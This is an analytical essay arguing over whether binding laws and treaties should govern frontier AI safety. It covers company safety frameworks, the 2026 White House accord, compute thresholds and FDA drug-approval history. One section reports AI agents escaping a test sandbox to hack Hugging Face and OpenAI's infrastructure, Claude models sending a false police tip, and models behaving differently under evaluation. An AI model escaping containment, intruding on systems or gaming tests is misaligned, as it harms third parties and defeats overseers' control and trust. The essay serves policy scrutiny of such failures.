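# Democratic oversight of AI safety: should binding laws and treaties govern AI as they govern medicine and nuclear power?

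## The argument for democratic control of AI safety, and the terms it uses

Democratic oversight of AI safety means that the people exposed to the risks of artificial intelligence can elect, question and remove the bodies that control those risks, either directly or through a legislature. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), a British public body that supports parliaments abroad, published an early case for it just before the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted for governments and AI companies on 1 and 2 November 2023. WFD argued that leaving safety measures to the AI industry "risks ceding democratic sovereignty". It said that medicine and nuclear power needed public governance to limit their dangers, and that democracies should likewise set binding laws and treaties for AI.

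Alex Read wrote those words as an associate of WFD, in *A Democratic Approach to Global Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety* (2023). The web edition is dated 27 October 2023. The printed brief is dated November and has a foreword that WFD's chief executive, Anthony Smith, added after the summit. According to a disclaimer, the views are Read's and not necessarily those of WFD or the British government.

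The summit dealt with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Read asked members of parliament (MPs) to consider licences for the companies that build it, safety and transparency standards in statute, and compulsory independent audits that include tests for dangerous capabilities. Another proposal would require developers, the companies or other bodies that train AI models, to spend a significant share of their research budgets on safety and ethics. Read also said that MPs should summon company heads, request records, cross-examine experts, check that regulators have enough money and, once treaties exist, monitor whether states comply. They should also consult the public, perhaps through citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people work out policy together. Read called for training for MPs and cross-party groups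 within a year, and specialised committees and in-house technical staff within five. Read conceded that some of the legal powers are useful only in countries with an advanced AI industry.

Read compared AI with medicine and nuclear power in one sentence of this statement, without showing how either regime works or why either model should carry over to AI. The comparison has nevertheless found support inside the industry. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules, and asked Congress for mandatory ones. Fortune (2025) reported that when a television interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

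### The argument in premises

Read did not set the reasoning out in steps. Spelled out, it needs four premises:

1. A safety standard fixes how much risk people outside the company must bear.
2. Where to fix it is a value judgement as well as a technical one.
3. Those who make that judgement should answer to the people exposed to the risk.
4. Companies answer to their owners and customers.

If all four hold, developers should not have the last word on safety standards.

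Aviation is the clearest example of a standard that sets a level of risk, where designers work to about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. AI developers rarely state such a level. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues argue that a developer that states no tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards. Customers may accept the risk of a faulty chatbot answer when they buy the product, but they cannot accept the risk of an engineered pathogen on behalf of the people it would harm who had never used the model.

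Altman gave a good example of the value judgement in an interview reported in Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things*. He said the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and he described a fundamental difference of worldview from Anthropic. Better measurement would not settle that difference, because it concerns how much harm the benefits are worth.

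The technical part is still large, and it is a problem for the second premise. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks. If nobody can estimate a risk's probability, nobody can check whether it stays below a maximum set by parliament. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that, for high-risk AI systems, a public authority decide the acceptable failure rate and standards bodies turn that number into technical requirements. No major jurisdiction has set such a rate. The scheme also seems to suit a system with one definite task, such as avoiding collisions, better than a general-purpose model whose worst failures have no accident record. For frontier AI, legislators may have to settle for a coarser decision about which safeguards to require for which capabilities.

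The third premise comes from democratic theory. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Daniel Bogiatzis-Gibbons starts from the principle that people who take part in an activity or are affected by it should control it. He uses the sociologist Ulrich Beck's term "subpolitics" for political choices made by a closed circle of specialists, such as a standards committee deciding what counts as fair. He answers the libertarian objection that a model is its owner's property by arguing that AI systems often draw on open-source code, public subsidy and other people's data, so no owner produced them alone. He admits that it is hard to say exactly whom an AI system affects. Many of the people affected live under another state's legislature, which is the main reason for wanting treaties as well as statutes.

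AI companies answer to courts as well as to their owners and customers. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection and competition agency, points out in *Slippery slop* that product liability, negligence and consumer law already apply to AI developers, and that several judges have let such suits go forward. But a court usually acts after an injury, and damages are a poor remedy for a catastrophe. Alyssa Wong, in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight*, raises a different difficulty, which is that doctors and lawyers regulate themselves well in many countries. But they usually do so under powers that legislatures grant by statute and can revoke, whereas an AI developer with a policy on its website has no such statute behind it.

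### Whether legislatures would do better

So the premises are in fair shape, but they show only that developers are the wrong final judges. Legislatures might be worse ones.

The most common complaint is that lawmakers know too little about AI. Verity Harding, who worked for the British politician Nick Clegg before moving to Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, told TIME of a "huge democratic deficit" between what elected representatives knew and what technology companies knew. Wong adds that lawmakers without expertise come to depend on the industry and may copy its rules into statute. Bogiatzis-Gibbons answers that democratic control does not require the public to steer every technical decision, and that lay bodies can hear expert witnesses, provided the experts compete with one another. The lack of expertise is also partly due to funding, which legislatures control. Karen Kornbluh (2026),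 in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, puts the budget of the American government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, against $2.1 billion for federal oversight of drugs. British regulators told MPs that a shortage of resources hampered them more than a shortage of powers, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

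Lawmaking is also slow. Wong regards part of the delay as necessary for hearing many views before deciding, which is fair, but the delay does more harm when a new generation of models arrives while a bill is still in committee. Kornbluh would write firm deadlines into statutes, with default rules that take effect if an agency misses them, as Congress did for hazardous waste. That would speed up agencies, but it wouldn't help a legislature that cannot pass the statute.

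Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it regulates more than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit, since rules can keep competitors out. When OpenAI asked for mandatory rules, Ana-Maria Stanciuc (2026) remarked in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that a company asking for regulation usually has a particular kind in mind. According to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*, critics close to the White House went further and accused the large developers of seeking rules that would protect their dominance. Lehane responded that the rules should apply only to the handful of laboratories at the frontier. Industries can also weaken laws they dislike. Laura MacCleery (2026), in *America’s AI Governance Crisis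 Is a Democracy Crisis*, counts more than 150 lobbyists working against Colorado's AI statute.

Defenders of binding rules reply that self-regulation amounts to regulatory capture from the start, because the regulators and the regulated are the same people. This reply is good but incomplete, because a captured agency can use the force of law to shut out rivals, which a company's own policy cannot do.

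The last objection is that states abuse power. Mackenzie Austin (2026) recounts in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that in 2026 President Trump threatened frontier developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. Austin objects that no legislature had chosen this policy and no public process had produced it. This matters because a government can control AI developers without itself being bound by a legislature. Even elections protect people imperfectly. Bogiatzis-Gibbons gives the example of two main parties that both favour unlawful surveillance of a minority, which leaves voters no real choice. He therefore wants the state's own AI use to be public, to rest on validly enacted law, and to have a supervisor independent of the executive.

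### Delegation, and what keeps agencies answerable

Legislatures delegate, meaning that they transfer detailed decisions, such as those about drug trials and reactor inspections, to an agency, a standards body or a private tester. Political scientists call the legislature the principal, which has the authority but lacks time and knowledge, and the body it delegates to the agent, which has the knowledge but may have other aims. Legislatures take that risk because specialists can judge technical questions better and revise rules faster than legislators can amend statutes. An agency less exposed to elections can also keep to a policy that politicians would be tempted to drop. Less creditably, it can take the blame for unpopular decisions.

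Several controls hold the agent to its task. The statute limits what it may do, and procedural law can require it to publish proposals and respond to comments. Legislators set its budget and question its heads. Courts can annul decisions that exceed its powers, and its leaders can be dismissed. Constant inspection is expensive, so legislators rely heavily on complaints from the people affected. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz called these complaints "fire alarms" and constant inspection "police patrols". Complaints are a weak check on internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model that it has not released, because outsiders may not know about it.

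Private bodies can do delegated work if a public body supervises them. American brokers regulate themselves through the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which is overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Austin notes that in October 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were building a body on this model, but without a public supervisor.

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not bar presidents from removing FTC members without cause. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent and lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Rebecca Slaughter, the commissioner Trump had dismissed, had argued that independence lets commissions decide on the facts and the merits. James Burnham,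 a lawyer from both Trump administrations, objected to Congress's limits on removal; Texas Standard reported both views. Burnham's side has a democratic point, since voters elect presidents but not commissioners. But an agency whose heads the president can dismiss at will answers first to the executive, and if Congress put it in charge of AI safety, Congress could not count on it to resist a president. Kornbluh concludes that Congress should write more of the duties into the statute itself.

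### Kinds of rule

People use the word "rules" for instruments of very different strength. A binding rule is set by law or treaty, and breaching it has legal consequences. A voluntary commitment is a promise by a developer that no court or regulator can enforce as such. A technical standard specifies in detail how to meet a requirement.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Who enforces it | Who can change it |
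|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | A developer, alone or with others | No public authority; at most staff, customers and the press apply pressure | The developer, at any time |
| Technical standard | Often a private standards body | Nobody, unless a law or contract refers to it | The body that wrote it |
| Statute | A legislature | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | The legislature; in some countries courts can strike it down |
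| Executive order | A president, within existing powers | Government departments | The same president or the next, without a vote in the legislature |
| Treaty | States, by negotiation and usually ratification | The parties, sometimes through an international body | The parties together; a single state can often withdraw |

The accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 described itself as "morally binding", so it is a voluntary commitment despite the word "binding". A company's promise can acquire legal force, however. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks, and, as Stelling and colleagues describe, the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its framework.

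### Compute thresholds

A rule for frontier AI also has to define which models it covers. One common way is to set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and the American Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set reporting duties at 10^26.

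A short rule gives a good estimate of where a model falls:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, only those count.

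Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold. The same model would reach that threshold with about 16.7 trillion tokens and the American one with about 167 trillion.

The main advantage of this method is that a developer can calculate training compute before training starts. However, compute is only a proxy for danger. Two models on either side of the 10^25 threshold may hardly differ, and better methods get more capability from the same compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) therefore advises against using training compute alone. It describes thresholds based on measured risk as promising but difficult to put into practice. Such thresholds require someone to run the tests and others to trust the results.

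### Five questions for any regime

A company policy, a drug approval, a reactor licence and a treaty have little in common on paper. Five questions make them comparable.

1. Who decides how much risk is acceptable? A legislature can fix the level, delegate the choice or, by passing no law, leave it to developers.
2. Who holds the evidence? Much depends on whether an independent evaluator, a tester outside the developer's control, can check its safety claims. Between states the equivalent is verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it.
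3. Who must prove what? The burden of proof is the duty to show that something is safe, or that it is dangerous, before a decision goes one's way. Approval before release puts it on the developer, who may not sell or use the product until a public authority has agreed.
4. Who can stop an activity, and at which point: during training, during internal deployment, at release or only after harm?
5. Who can overrule or remove the decider? It may be a legislature, a court, a president, a board of directors or nobody at all.

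## Company commitments: safety standards set by AI developers

Developers' promises still govern most of what happens to a frontier model before its release. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, among them the EU's AI Act and the American rules for medical devices. Rost considers voluntary commitments the weakest of the six in design, but he includes them because they are the mechanism in operation for the most capable systems.

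The system of company commitments dates from July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises to the Biden White House. These included having outsiders test their models before release and protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. Nine more companies joined over the following year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries, including China, made more specific promises. Each would publish a safety framework stating the level at which it considered risks intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind did so days before the summit. The governments that hosted these events let each company decide what level of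 risk was intolerable.

### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, is a useful example because it is fairly clear about who decides.

1. OpenAI defines the dangerous capabilities. It tracks three fields: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. In each it describes a High level of capability and a worse one, Critical. A model is High in biology, for example, if it would give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. OpenAI picked the fields and wrote the levels.
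2. OpenAI tests the model. Staff run quick automated tests and, where those suggest a problem, slower ones such as trials with experts. OpenAI chooses the tests, and it brings in outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them.
3. OpenAI judges the result. A panel of its own staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the test report and decides whether the model has reached a level.
4. OpenAI chooses the safeguards. A High model needs them before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. The same panel judges whether they sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
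5. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and accepts whatever risk remains. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI judges itself at all five steps. Like most manufacturers, it tests its own products, but nobody outside the company has to agree with the result before the model goes on sale.

OpenAI's definition of severe harm is more concrete than most developers', but it covers only how bad an outcome would be. OpenAI gives no figure for how likely thousands of deaths would have to be before it must hold a model back. Recent models can also detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, as Rost points out. Even an entirely honest company may therefore get the wrong answer at step 2, and publishing the results would not correct it.

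### Changing the promises, and keeping them

A company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes, and revisions so far have loosened some requirements and tightened others. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability. It also added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change publicly. Google DeepMind tightened its framework in September 2025, adding a level for harmful manipulation and extending its safety reviews to large internal deployments.

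Anthropic made the largest change. Its 2023 policy promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. TIME reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise. Under the new policy, it would publish regular risk reports and would delay development only if it both led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argued that stopping alone while rivals carried on would not help anyone. This is a serious argument, but every developer can make it, so each has grounds to loosen its promises as soon as another does.

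Even where California's SB 53 makes a safety framework enforceable, the developer still writes it. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in his newsletter, thezvi, that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its existing policy, and he describes the two as one submission for the law and another "for real".

It is harder to measure whether companies keep their promises than what they promise. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight White House commitments into a rubric and scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

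These scores probably understate what the companies do, because the method counts only public disclosure and a company might have good reasons not to reveal how it guards its model weights. Still, a promise is of little use to outsiders who cannot check it, and they could not check whether most companies had kept one of the more important of the eight promises.

### The incidents of July to October 2026

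In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks with the usual safeguards switched off. The models left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased internal research model was mainly responsible.

The dates matter more here than the techniques. The July dates come mostly from Reuters, as summarised in The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, and from Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026). The May date comes from OpenAI's later report, which Metz and Stone describe in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*.

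| Date in 2026 | Who knew, and who told whom |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team notices that models under test have reached the open internet |
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and blames an autonomous AI agent system |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff find clues in internal logs that their own models did it |
| About 20 July | The two companies first speak; Hugging Face has already brought in the FBI |
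| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |
| 25 September | OpenAI says that it has notified dozens of other organisations about its models' activity |

OpenAI had a warning eight weeks before its public statement, and it acknowledged in August that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

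The victim, a technology company able to trace an intrusion, raised the alarm. A school or a small charity might not have noticed anything. By late September the organisations affected included public bodies. The New York Times and the Wall Street Journal named the departments of Commerce and Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. "Misaligned" here means that the models pursued their tasks in ways nobody had approved.

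OpenAI also held the evidence. On 25 July Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked OpenAI to give independent researchers the complete records. Two days later OpenAI had not agreed (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). A spokesperson said the company was conducting its own review with external advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*).

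OpenAI then let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of advanced AI, examine its logs. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the narrow terms. The researchers could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they spent six days in all, and could examine only the week of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave them more than 1,000 very long transcripts, which they needed AI models to help them read. METR's chief scientist found those models "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers, said the team did not learn how the agents had organised themselves until its last day.

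METR's 91-page report was unflattering to OpenAI, so the invitation did give the public information it would not otherwise have had. But Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought that the team had examined only a small part of the affair, and arguably not the most important part. He was more worried by the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI's 38-page report covered the whole two months in less depth. METR also acknowledged in a footnote that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies", and a developer can decline to invite it back. METR separately called for investigators who could run the models involved and analyse their training data, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

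On 16 September OpenAI published rules for disclosing such incidents in future. Staff report a case to the company's senior safety leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI said it would now publish cases before it had finished investigating or fixing them, and it released six at once. One had taken place in October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives 25 May as the date OpenAI discovered several of the others, nearly four months before the public heard of them.

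Anthropic's disclosures were slow as well. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. It called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, a Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the case, a delay the police called "unacceptable", Fortune reported in October.

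Rost borrows a test of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens, and it fits these cases well. The test requires that outsiders can observe the conduct, that a competent body can demand an explanation, and that the same body can impose consequences. Outsiders learned a good deal about the incidents of 2026, but late and on terms the companies set. The explanations were voluntary, and so were most of the consequences, such as OpenAI's closer monitoring and Anthropic's suspension of internet access. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, said he could not be sure the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, because reporting such incidents was still voluntary.

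### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The US government responded with another voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Four of the executives run AI developers: Amodei (Anthropic), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, and Jensen Huang signed for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft had joined the 2023 commitments, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting with Trump and did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

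Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. It has four layers of "controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, and ensure that it does not hack into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems

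Two of these layers would partly separate the people who build a model from the people who judge it, but each company decides how much. The signatories agreed on no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each can choose its own. OpenAI already had a board committee on safety and security when its models attacked Hugging Face.

Connor Martin used to negotiate binding agreements with companies for the American committee that screens foreign investment. The law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he holds the accord to the same standard. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. Martin writes that any government lawyer would strike both words, because nobody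 can prove that a company has broken a promise worded that way. He finds "will" only in a promise to meet regularly. This is slightly too harsh, since the companies also say they are "committed to doing this". But no outsider can enforce that phrase either, and Martin considers the accord less detailed than the commitments of 2023.

His stronger point is that a company has limited staff and computing power, and moving them from capability to safety makes business sense only if the next dollar spent on safety earns as much as one spent on capability. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion, so it cannot easily ignore that calculation, which the accord did not change.

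The people in the room described the accord differently. Trump praised its "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. Amodei's view is consistent with the text, in which the signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time.

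### Anthropic's voluntary slowdown

In September, Amodei had already gone further on Anthropic's behalf, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up AI research and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a more capable group of agents might behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over a large share of the computers on the internet.

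He therefore committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside testers with continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic had begun working with some by November, and OpenAI made a similar promise. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, praises both but finds that neither company has given the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

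Amodei (2026) announced further measures on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. To improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

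The training delay probably has little effect on the wider danger. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, modelled it in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), and their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days. That seems plausible, because the delay affects one training run at one company while its other research and its rivals continue. The estimate does not cover what Anthropic's security staff might achieve in six weeks, which was the delay's stated purpose.

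The pause on releases also leaves open what happens inside the company. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at both firms no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. It said both firms have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Outsiders cannot tell how widespread the employees' doubts are, but Anthropic is surely right about internal models,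 because an unreleased one did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf objects that none of this should be up to Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written after the September essay, Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he argues that it comes second to commercial ambition, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei warned of disaster. He also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them once they get in its way. Anthropic's retreat from its 2023 promise to pause lends some support to that last charge.

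Karpf's most detailed criticism is of the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that backing, he expects money to undermine the evaluators' independence. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for the same work will eventually apply for jobs there, and that if the company's backers match staff pay, the evaluators will have a stake in its success. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. Peer review can work in an industry with a lot to hide, as it does among American nuclear operators, but they inspect one another under a government regulator that can shut down a plant.

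One argument for self-regulation is that developers have the models, the logs and most of the people who understand them. In May 2026 METR published a report on the risks of AI agents inside companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information for the report, which documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. No statute required the companies to cooperate, and a legislature would have struggled to specify what to ask for.

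Companies can also act quickly. OpenAI published its disclosure rules eight weeks after admitting that its models had attacked Hugging Face, which is faster than most bills reach a committee vote. Speed is less of an advantage when a company loosens its rules, which the voluntary system lets it do just as quickly.

Amodei adds that good practice spreads through competition, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. His evidence is his own experience, and Mowshowitz suspects some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Amodei also admits that the race works best for a company in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

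Finally, a company's policy can serve as a model for a law. Legislators can see what a safety framework looks like in use before they require one, as California's did. OpenAI described its disclosure rules as a first step towards standards for the whole industry. But the company whose policy is copied may gain an advantage. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to make every developer run the tests that Anthropic already runs. A rule that one developer already follows is feasible, but it may also be the rule that burdens that developer least.

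Amodei and Karpf are closer on the need for law than Karpf's title suggests. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he has proposed principles for a federal statute. Karpf's remaining objection is to letting the industry shape that statute.

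## Medicines: approval before sale

Before 1906, American drug makers decided for themselves whether a product was fit to sell, much as AI developers do now. Congress did not fully hand that decision to a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), until 1962, and it took its two largest steps toward doing so after disasters.

### How the burden of proof moved

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled drugs, but it did not require makers to submit anything to the government before selling a drug. Officials had to prove that a label was false and misleading before they could take a drug off the market, as Meadows (2006) recounts in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*. After the government seized a worthless cancer remedy in 1910, the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not cover false claims about whether a drug worked. Congress banned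 such claims in 1912, but only where officials could prove that the seller intended fraud. In one case, they prosecuted a former shirt salesman who sold an extract of horsetail weed for diabetes, but the jury found for him even after seeing the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it.

A stronger bill reached the Senate in 1933 and stalled. Four years later, the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine for throat infections that contained diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The company's laboratory had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI approval, but nobody had checked whether it was toxic. It killed 107 people. Massengill's only offence, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, was calling the product an "elixir",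 a word the rules reserved for drugs containing ethanol.

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before selling it. This moved the burden of proof to the company, but if the FDA did not object within 60 days, the drug was approved by default and could go on sale.

The weakness of that default became clear with thalidomide, a German sleeping pill that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. The American application reached Frances Kelsey in 1960, in her first month as an FDA reviewer. She judged the evidence of safety inadequate and refused approval despite dozens of visits from the American licensee, as Javorsky describes in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*. Because a drug was approved automatically if the FDA did not object within 60 days, Kelsey had to keep finding the application incomplete before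 each deadline. By 1961 reports of severe birth defects were arriving from Europe, where the drug harmed at least 10,000 children. The United States had 17 cases, some of them caused by samples that the licensee had given doctors for trials, which the law hardly controlled.

Senator Estes Kefauver had already spent years holding hearings on drug prices and the poor evidence behind drug claims, so Congress had a bill ready. The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of October 1962 required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled studies". A drug now needed the FDA's approval before it could be sold, whereas previously it could go on sale unless the FDA objected. New rules for trials required participants' informed consent. The change also affected drugs already on the market. In 1966, according to the FDA's chronology, the agency commissioned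 a review of 4,000 drugs that had gone on sale since 1938 on evidence of safety alone.

Congress required drugs to be "safe" and "effective" but never set a numerical limit on acceptable harm. It left the FDA to weigh each drug's benefits against its risks. A legislature can evidently control a dangerous product without fixing a failure rate, so the lack of one for AI is less of an obstacle than it might seem.

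### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this kind of regime approval regulation. Its core is a pair of linked powers: the regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may continue. In the United States a new drug goes through these stages:

1. Permission to test on people. The firm shows the FDA its animal results and its plan for human trials. A review board of scientists and laypeople must also agree.
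2. Trials. Phase I looks for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers. Phases II and III test safety and effectiveness in patients, eventually in thousands of them.
3. Review. The firm submits its results, and an FDA team normally has 6 to 10 months to decide. It may ask an advisory committee of outside experts, which usually meets in public and whose advice does not bind it.
4. Labelling. The FDA approves the drug for stated uses, with a label that draws its doses and warnings from the trials.
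5. Monitoring. Firms must report harmful effects that appear after sale, and doctors and patients may do so. The FDA can also require further trials.
6. Withdrawal. A new risk usually leads to a new warning, and in rare cases the drug comes off the market.

Drug companies run and pay for their own trials, but the FDA sees the plan in advance, receives the data and can inspect the sites that produced them. OpenAI, by contrast, decided which records its outside investigators could read. Advocates of the drug model sometimes overlook the companies' role. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, cites drug trials as proof that other dangerous industries do not assess their own risks, which is only partly right because the companies produce the evidence.

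Drug companies also have a continuing reason to cooperate because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, they earn most from their newest products. Even a rich firm therefore needs the regulator's good opinion for its next application. The FDA has less leverage over a company after approving its drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later firms had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

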